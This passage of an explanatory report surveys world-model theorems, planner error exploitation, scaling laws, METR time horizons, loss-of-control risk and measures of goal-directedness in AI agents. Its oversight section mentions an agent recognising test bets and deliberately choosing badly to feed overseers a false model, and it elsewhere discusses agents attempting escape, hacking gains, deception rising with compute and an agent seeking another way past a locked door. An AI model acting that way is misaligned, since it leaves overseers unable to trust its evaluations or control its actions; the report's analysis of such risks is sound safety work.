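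The experiment is weak evidence for the theorem's main claim because these agents were model-based. Each one learned an explicit world model and planned with it, as MuZero does. The recovery procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a world model from an agent that has one, but not that an agent built without a world model would acquire one.

### Where the assumptions fail

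The theorem assumes a finite environment whose probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent observes everything, can get from any state to any other, and never randomises. Most of these assumptions fail in a real hospital, where engineers repair lifts, staff change their habits, and the robot can't see through doors.

The assumption that the agent can reach every state seems especially important for safety. The bets work because the agent can always go back and try again. A robot that breaks the only vial of a drug cannot return to the state in which the vial was whole. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible outcomes, which are the ones people would most want an agent to predict correctly. An agent could still learn about them from text or simulation, but the proof doesn't show that it must.

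Two later papers relax other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two lamps by tossing a coin would achieve at least half the best possible success rate and reveal nothing. The paper also shows that much simpler goals, each with only two alternative sequences, are enough.

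His extension to agents that can't observe everything is stranger. The test goals have no deadline, so after the first flash the robot can wander at random and will eventually make its 10 calls. It might complete the goal without detecting that it had. A robot with no working sensors could be optimal at these bets as long as it had the right probabilities. As Cifuentes notes, the result fails if the goals are about what the agent observes instead of the true state of the world, and a penalty for taking too long might also make it fail.

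*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies goals about observations. Several hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so good performance is no longer enough to identify the true probabilities. Nayebi proves a weaker result, that the agent's memory must distinguish any histories that call for clearly different predictions. For example, a closed lift door looks the same to a robot whether the lift is broken or on another floor. If the robot's goals depend on the difference, it has to remember whether it passed a repair crew.

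Nayebi also replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average one, which fits real agents better but guarantees less accuracy. Part of his error bound shrinks as the number of trials grows, but the rest depends on the average failure rate and does not shrink with more trials. An average failure rate of 1 per cent allows an average error of about one percentage point, however long the goals are. He adds that, under any theorem of this kind, an agent need not represent distinctions that its goals never test. If no delivery ever depends on whether a nurse is waiting for the lift, the robot can be excellent at deliveries without having a model of nurses.

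Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses such a model to plan.

### How planning exploits errors

Byrnes points out that a planner favours plans it rates as better than they are. This also happens when the objective is exactly right and only the world model's predictions are wrong.

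Suppose 100 plans are all worth 0, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate, which will be about 2.5, even though that plan is worth 0. Suppose we also add a plan that is worth 2 and that the model evaluates exactly. The planner should choose it every time, because it is the only plan worth more than 0.

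| Worthless plans considered | Average estimate for the best-looking one | Chance that it beats the good plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | almost 100% |

With this model, a longer search makes the outcome worse. Halving the model's errors reverses this result, reducing the 90 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. So extra compute can help a planner if it is used to improve the model, but can harm it if it is used to search more plans with the same model.

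In practice, similar plans share errors, which weakens the search's tendency to pick plans the model overrates. But models tend to be least accurate in situations for which they had little data, so a long search may particularly favour unfamiliar plans. One remedy is to lower a plan's score where the model is uncertain, as MOPO does, but this only works if the system can tell where its model is unreliable.

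Errors also compound over the steps of a plan. Suppose a plan works only if ten events all happen, each with a probability of 0.5. A model that estimates each probability at 0.575, the largest overestimate the theorem allows in the depth-101 example, makes the plan look about four times as likely to succeed as it is.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 163 works, traces how such errors lead to unsafe actions. In its hypothetical example, a robot approaches an obstacle hidden from view. The robot's internal state no longer tracks the obstacle's position, so the world model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it. A delay in carrying out commands then leaves too little time to stop. Better memory, a more cautious planner or faster brakes could each have prevented the collision. What the robot observes afterwards also feeds into its later estimates,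 and possibly its training, so an error can outlast the incident. A policy trained on a world model's simulated experience, as Dreamer's is, can keep the model's biases even though it no longer uses the model's predictions.

Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive accuracy alone cannot show that a system is safe, because two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in which action is safe. Nayebi's result adds to this problem, since competence forces a model to be accurate only about what the goals test. Designers who want the robot to predict harm to nurses would have to include goals or training data in which nurses matter.

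### What this means for safety

If the theorem carries over to realistic settings, developers cannot make an agent generally competent while keeping it ignorant of how its environment works. Richens and colleagues argue that there is therefore no "model-free" shortcut to general agents. Their proof assumes competence at only a small set of simple goals, yet the resulting model contains enough information, in principle, to plan for any well-defined objective in the same environment. For example, a robot that learned how lifts work in order to deliver parcels could, in principle, use the same knowledge to plan how to take control of a lift.

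The same result could help overseers. Many safety proposals need an accurate model of the environment to check an agent's plans, and people may not be able to build one for domains the agent understands better than they do. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from the agent itself. Their method needs only the agent's choices, so it would work on a system whose internal parameters are secret. The guaranteed accuracy improves as the agent gets better at long tasks.

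Nobody has yet shown that this method works at a useful scale. The test environment had 2,000 probabilities to recover (20 states, 5 actions and 20 possible next states). An environment with a million states and the same five actions would have five trillion, and a hospital described in any detail has far more than a million states. The method also relies on the agent choosing competently when tested. An agent that recognised the bets as a test and deliberately chose badly would give its overseers a false model. And because the overseers supply the goal of each bet, the agent's choices don't reveal what it would pursue if left to itself.

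Overseers might also want to know the agent's own predictions, including its mistakes, because they would explain why it prefers a bad plan. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers these predictions if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model. This is a different assumption, which an agent with a poor planner might not meet.

Another approach is to have a language model write an explicit world model that people and programs can read. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal et al., 2026) tested this with five language models on nine simple games, three times each. Of the 135 resulting world models, 134 passed a strict check that they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 of those exactly matched the researchers' reference model. Structural agreement with the reference averaged 0.37 out of 1,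 and the most common error was adding structure that the reference didn't contain. Newer language models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 5 produced one exact match in 27 attempts, while the much older Llama 3.3 produced nine. The low scores probably overstate the problem, because the language models' reasoning was switched off and the scoring can penalise a sound world model that divides the game into states differently. Still, a world model that runs without errors may describe the wrong game, and a planner or safety check that relies on it would then be using the wrong rules.

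## How capabilities grow with compute and data

A planner's predictions improve with training, and researchers can forecast roughly how fast this happens in language models. Reinforcement learning and search also improve with compute, but researchers understand their scaling curves less well.

### Prediction

Researchers usually measure how well a language model predicts a text by its *loss*, the average of −ln p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a *perplexity* of 2. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and it equals the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model equally uncertain.

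In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly, as a power law, with more parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), data or compute. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind combined parameters and data in one formula in 2022:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what people write. The other two terms are the added loss from using a finite network and finite data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations.

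| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Predicted loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.58 | 13.2 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 | 2.39 | 10.9 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.13 | 8.4 |

With only 20 billion tokens, even an infinitely large network would have a loss of about 2.23. From the first row to the last, compute increases a hundredfold and the loss falls by 0.45. Another hundredfold increase in compute, split in the same way, lowers the loss by only 0.22.

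Kaplan's team advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger networks. Hoffmann's team later found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They showed that a network with 70 billion parameters could outperform one with 280 billion that was trained with about as much compute but far less data. A 2024 reanalysis of their results produced different constants, so the table is a better guide to the shape of the curve than to exact losses.

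The formula doesn't predict which skills come with a given loss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of the company's models on its own code, which it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could use written reasoning productively. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Code is easier to predict than ordinary text, so these losses can't be compared with those in the table. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. A developer can therefore forecast the next model's loss without knowing which dangers to test for.

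OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently fallen much faster than before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI attributes most of the change to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to AI systems automating the research.

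In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact, because the set of test code is small and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration. He notes that loss hardly differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from what developers did after this first stage of training.

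### Reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a similar law for reinforcement learning. Every 100 training steps, they had the model answer 1,000 held-out prompts 16 times each and recorded the share of correct answers, called the pass rate. An S-shaped curve fitted the results better than a power law:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

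R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A change to the training method can raise the ceiling or just reach the same ceiling sooner, and a short run may not show which it does. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey, reports that the project used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the processors that do most AI training). It also reports that a larger model overtook a smaller one while using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute, so the benefit of reinforcement learning depends partly on the model it starts with.

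Later work questions how soon the ceiling matters. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau usually appears only at a late stage that most training runs never reach, and several groups have used a simpler law in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount. Both laws fit the observed data almost perfectly. An invented example shows why they are hard to tell apart. Suppose R₀ is 20 per cent, A is 60 per cent, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours, and somebody fits the simpler law to the first three rows below.

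| GPU-hours | Pass rate on the S-shaped curve | Pass rate if every doubling adds the same |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 20,000 | 47% | 47% |
| 40,000 | 52% | 53% |
| 160,000 | 58% | 67% |
| 1,280,000 | 60% | 87% |

The two laws still give nearly the same predictions at twice the fitted compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that extrapolating about that far was highly reliable in mathematics and less reliable in coding and planning. A developer deciding whether to use 64 times the fitted compute would need to know which law holds, and could not tell from the early data.

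Even without a ceiling on performance, equal gains per doubling mean that each gain takes twice as much additional compute as the last. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark results for its reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. He found that matching the improvement from 100 times as much inference compute typically required 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. Developers could make such increases because they started from a very low base. If reinforcement learning uses a thousandth of the compute of the earlier text-prediction stage, multiplying it by 1,000 only doubles total training compute. The next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the compute of the text-prediction stage. Ord concludes that such increases will soon be impractical.

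Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply from a research group that tracks AI trends, agrees that inference compute is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve sometimes. But it says that data on reinforcement learning is limited and that developers have probably made the method much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models. It also points out that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that no amount of extra inference compute had made possible, a benefit that a single exchange rate leaves out.

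### Search at inference

Researchers first measured the trade-off between training and inference compute in board games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Playing strength rose with the logarithm of training compute, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that the rate was the same for every board size. With about ten times as much training compute, Jones could cut the search during play roughly fifteenfold without weakening the program.

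Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less compute during play than in training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that a search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the program's moves across all the positions it might meet. He also suggests a simple model of how compute helps, in which each player has a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, and the player with the best strategy wins. If one player draws two strategies at random and the other draws one, the first player has the best of the three two times in three. With ten times its opponent's compute, a player would win ten games in eleven.

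Ord's figures imply a much worse trade-off between training and inference for reasoning models. If 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning gives the same gain as 100 times as much inference, then ten times as much reinforcement learning matches only about three times as much inference. However, Jones varied all of a program's training, while Ord's figure covers only a late stage that builds on a network already trained on text. Ord expects most further gains from this kind of training to come from longer reasoning, which users pay for again with every answer. Epoch AI replies that the price of a given level of capability falls quickly, so the expense may not last.

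According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computation a day in October 2026, at list prices, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. An agent's capability depends partly on how much computation it uses after training, so a safety test that allows it $10 of computation may miss what the same network can do with $10,000.

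### How long a task agents can finish

METR expresses the combined effect of these improvements as a length of time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time that humans typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs the model on the same tasks. It assumes that success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

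P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and β sets how sharply success falls. With an h of four hours and a β of 1, the model would succeed on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 94 per cent of 15-minute tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks in human time. It isn't the time for which an agent can run, and an agent may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

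| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

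The values for GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.6 are from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the value for Mythos is from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The rest are from METR's January 2026 update. A correction in March lowered the January values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

In the January update, the horizon doubled every 131 days measured from 2023 and every 89 days measured from 2024. Several later estimates of the doubling time are near four months, which means an eightfold increase each year. These rates depend partly on the choice of tasks. The earlier task suite gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. Switching to the new suite lowered METR's horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent.

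METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, which has few tasks that long. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires enough tasks that the model fails. The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.6, whose estimate ranged from 5 to 66 hours, and METR later published three conflicting values for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more trustworthy than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. It could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might bias the doubling time too. *On the estimation and validity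 of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It found that, for AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take them 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth around 2024.

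In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This gap is roughly what one would expect, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer.

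Records of real work show a similar gap. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, although METR had put Mythos's time horizon at 16 hours or more in the spring. After adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, Ramez Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks had given durations 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

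Naam also finds that growth at OpenAI was much slower than the benchmarks predicted. The difference in growth is less certain than the gap. Researchers may assign harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress, and an expert who knows a codebase can do in minutes what takes METR's testers hours. But the gap is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a 16-hour horizon can replace two days of a researcher's work.

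### Whether growth will continue

The case for continued or faster growth now rests largely on AI systems that help to build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation inside the company. In passages quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this conclusion properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of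 the acceleration.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded. If AI systems let a company make two years of progress in one year, and the resulting systems let it make four years of progress in the next, Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This assumes that each gain in capability keeps producing a proportionate gain in research speed. That could fail even if the AI systems keep improving, because experiments still take compute and time.

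Ord's argument implies slower growth, because reinforcement learning no longer starts from a small amount of compute and each further gain requires more compute than the last. The argument assumes a fixed training method, though, and better methods can reduce the compute needed for each gain. The acceleration at Anthropic would be an example if METR is right that faster growth in compute did not cause it.

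LeCun thinks that scaling up language models will never produce human-level intelligence, because they lack the separate world model and planner in his own design. He also argued that their errors compound, and so expected them to struggle with long tasks. Since GPT-4, however, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, has grown more than 250-fold. This is evidence against his argument about errors, but software tasks hardly test his broader claim that these systems do not understand the physical world.

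Over the next year or so, performance on checkable tasks seems more likely to keep improving than to stop suddenly. OpenAI's loss has fallen faster, and success on its longer research tasks at least doubled between March and October. These results don't show that judgement will improve at the same rate. If it doesn't, people will remain the bottleneck in research, and Cotra's extrapolation will turn out wrong.

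### Whether risk grows with compute

Bengio and colleagues claim that loss of control becomes both more likely and more severe as agents get more compute. That claim depends on several premises, and capability trends are evidence for only some of them.

One premise of the argument is that more compute produces agents that can carry out longer and more difficult plans. The scaling laws and time horizons support this well, but better methods and data also contribute, so limiting compute alone would not stop capabilities from growing. The argument also requires that agents improve at the specific skills they would need to escape. The evidence for hacking is fairly good, since a program can often check whether an attack worked, and OpenAI lists cybersecurity among the fields where its recent models have gained new capabilities. Time horizons are much weaker evidence about deception and persuasion,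 because METR's tasks mostly test software work.

The probability also depends on whether an agent would try to escape:

P(loss of control) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Suppose that a larger model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1 to 10 per cent, while better training lowers the chance of an attempt from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. The probability of a successful attempt then halves, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Measurements of loss, pass rate or time horizon cannot rule this out, because they all measure what a system can do when given a task. Bengio and colleagues cite separate experiments in which models trained with more compute were more prone to deceptive behaviour.

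Capability trends show how quickly security and oversight would have to improve to keep up, but not whether they will. Pachocki forecasts that the main current methods of checking a model's alignment will degrade further as loss falls, but the same advances in capability could also provide better tools for defence.

The claim about severity needs fewer assumptions because it concerns the damage after control is lost. Capability trends support this claim for work done on a computer, but they provide little evidence about how well AI systems can control robots, since none of the measurements above involves a physical machine.

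## How goal-directed a system is, and whether scale makes it more so

Whether a more capable agent attempts something harmful depends partly on how strongly it pursues goals. Researchers define this in several ways, and the definitions can give different answers for the same system. Four systems show where they disagree:

- a thermostat that switches the boiler on below 20 degrees
- a chess program that stores the best move for every position in an endgame and simply looks it up
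- a language model trained only to predict text
- a language-model agent that somebody has asked to repair a faulty program

### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. He called this the *intentional stance*. It works well for the chess program, because someone who has never seen the stored table can still predict that the program won't give away its queen for nothing. It adds little for the thermostat, since the wiring is as easy to describe as the goal. A text predictor is harder to predict this way because it continues a document as the apparent writer would, for example continuing an invoice as an accountant would. Knowing who seems to be writing therefore helps more than ascribing a goal to the network. The stance helps with the repair agent only if the observer already has a good idea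 of which goal to ascribe.

Economists have a more formal definition. A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, and an *expected-utility maximiser* chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences fit this description if they satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
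- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which one it prefers.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that this definition excludes nothing, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches at random, for example, maximises a function that assigns 1 to the exact history in which it makes those twitches and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts this point and concludes that coherent preferences don't logically require goal-directed behaviour. All four systems pass the test, so we learn nothing about them from the result. The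 definition is more informative if the utility function may refer only to states of the world, such as the temperature of a room, and not to the system's own movements.

Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, looked instead for the abilities that goal pursuit requires. His 2020 list has six: self-awareness (representing itself as part of the world), planning (considering sequences of actions), consequentialism (ranking those sequences by their outcomes), scale (giving weight to distant effects), coherence (acting as a unit behind one plan) and flexibility (changing the plan when circumstances change). Each trait comes in degrees. The thermostat has practically none of them, and neither does the chess program, because all the planning happened when somebody computed its table. A text predictor might encode a great deal of information about the world without ranking any plans. The repair agent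 clearly plans and revises its plans after an error message, but it is much less clear whether it gives weight to anything beyond the repair.

### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that Ngo's traits leave too much room for interpretation. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

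In the main example, a mouse on ice can choose to go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 for going left. The experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to going left, its choice depends on where the cheese is likely to be, which is evidence that it was going right to get the cheese.

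By this definition a thermostat is not an agent. If somebody rewires the boiler so that it cools the house, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the house is cold. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to a change in the environment but the finished policy, whose parameters are fixed, generally does not.

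The stored chess table fails the test for the same reason, as does a text predictor whose training has ended. A language-model agent is an exception. Its parameters are also frozen, but it reads new information while it works, so it can pass the test without further training. For example, if its instructions say that the "delete" command now only archives files, a competent agent will use the command differently. This adaptability helps users but also calls for more care, because if engineers lock a door, the agent may look for another way in, whereas a robot with a fixed habit will keep pushing at the door.

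The test can also find goals that a designer missed. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proposed a recommender system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of its users, rather than actual clicks, and argued that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on how the model was trained. If engineers trained it on past users, it has learned how people's opinions shift after they see certain content. A change in how opinions shift would then change the predictions, and so the recommendations. By the causal test, such a system influences opinions in a goal-directed way.

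### A number for goal-directedness

Dennett's idea can also give a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we predict a system if we assume that it pursues a particular goal. For a system that makes one decision, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) is

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln p_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

where p_β(d | s) = exp(β·U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β·U(d′, s))

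Here s is the situation, d is the action the system takes, n is the number of available actions, and U(d, s) is the expected utility of the action. The sum in the second line runs over all actions d′, and the average is over what the system actually does. β represents competence. When β is 0, the model predicts random choices, and as β grows, it predicts the best action with more confidence. The formula uses the β that best predicts the system's actions and subtracts the accuracy of random guessing. For longer tasks, we add up the terms for all the decisions, and U also accounts for later choices.

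Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and that U is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The best β is ln 2, which predicts that the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average log-probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Predicting by coin toss would give −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the measure does not distinguish between seeking an outcome and avoiding it.

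A thermostat that always makes the right choice between two actions likewise scores 0.69 per decision, or about 16.6 for a day of hourly decisions. If the chess program has 30 legal moves and only one of them keeps the win, each correct move scores ln 30, or 3.4, so five such moves score 17, more than the thermostat scores in a day. This makes sense if MEG measures the amount of *evidence* for a goal, since a system is much less likely to pick the one right move in 30 by accident than the right one of two actions. But a program that looks up its moves gets the same score as one that finds the same moves by searching, because MEG depends only on behaviour.

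The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any system that always responds in the same way is perfectly goal-directed towards producing its own responses, which is Shah's objection. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by measuring goals over other variables, and they warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. A researcher could instead score a text predictor on whether its readers buy more soap. That score should be near zero unless the predictor's words vary in ways that sell soap. For the repair agent, the outcome might be whether the program works, but the measurement must also include the user's request, since the agent's goal changes with it.

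| | Thermostat | Look-up chess program | Text predictor | Repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | adds little | useful | seldom useful | useful |
| Expected utility | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Ngo's traits | practically none | practically none | few needed | several |
| Causal test | fails alone | fails alone | fails alone | can pass |
| MEG | high for temperature | high for winning | low for most outcomes in the world | depends on the outcome chosen |

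MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure, MEG, on a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge. As they made the policy more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score for the official goal fell even for perfect policies, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying. Calculating MEG requires running many policies in the same environment, which may be impractical for anything as complicated as a software agent. A low score can also mean that the researcher chose the wrong outcome to test. The score holds only for the situations tested, so a goal that predicts behaviour well in training may fail to predict it elsewhere, a problem known as goal misgeneralisation.

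### A language model in a maze

Because behaviour alone leaves these gaps, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also examined the network's internals in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, the whole of a grid as text and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes with a single route.

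The model always chose an optimal move on open floors and did so 67 per cent of the time in full mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model responded to the task rather than to a familiar layout. The model fetched the key and reached the goal every time a locked door blocked the way.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one, the model picked it up in 67 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this sometimes interfered with following its instructions. A single goal therefore predicts the model's behaviour well but not completely.

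To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained small networks, called *probes*, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70 per cent of the squares. They usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions but recovered the walls poorly. Another probe, applied just after the model finished its written reasoning, predicted its next move 66 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. The best result for predicting five moves in a row was 7 per cent, from activity recorded before the reasoning, against about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

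This offers a way to distinguish a system that lacks a goal from one that has the wrong map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were best moves on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from a blurred picture of the grid. The evidence is weaker in full mazes, where the share was 37 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for a decoded map that pointed in a random direction. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one, which would be unexpected if the decoded map guided them. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the way they reduced a blurred position to a single square.

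They also tried to change the model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. This worked only when they changed all the layers at once, so they have not shown that the model uses the maps and plans they decoded. They tested only one model, so the results don't show whether larger models are more goal-directed.

### The argument from exploitable preferences

Some safety researchers have argued that capable systems will become goal-directed whatever their designers intend. Their argument starts with how an agent can lose money by having inconsistent preferences. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent prefers brand A gloves to brand B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with a box of C. A trader offers it B, then A, then C again, and after three swaps it has the same brand it started with and £3 less. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

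The full argument has four further steps. An agent that loses resources in this way gets less of whatever it wants. Sufficiently advanced agents will therefore avoid such losses, because training removes the habit, they correct it themselves, or competitors drive out the agents that keep it. An agent that avoids all such losses must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so it behaves as if it maximised expected utility. Such an agent is goal-directed in the sense that worries people.

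In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) disputes the claim that an agent must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to avoid losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows what follows if an agent satisfies the axioms, but it does not show that violating them leads to any loss. Money-pump arguments are meant to show this, but they rest on further assumptions, and Thornley thinks one of the assumptions needed for Completeness is probably false.

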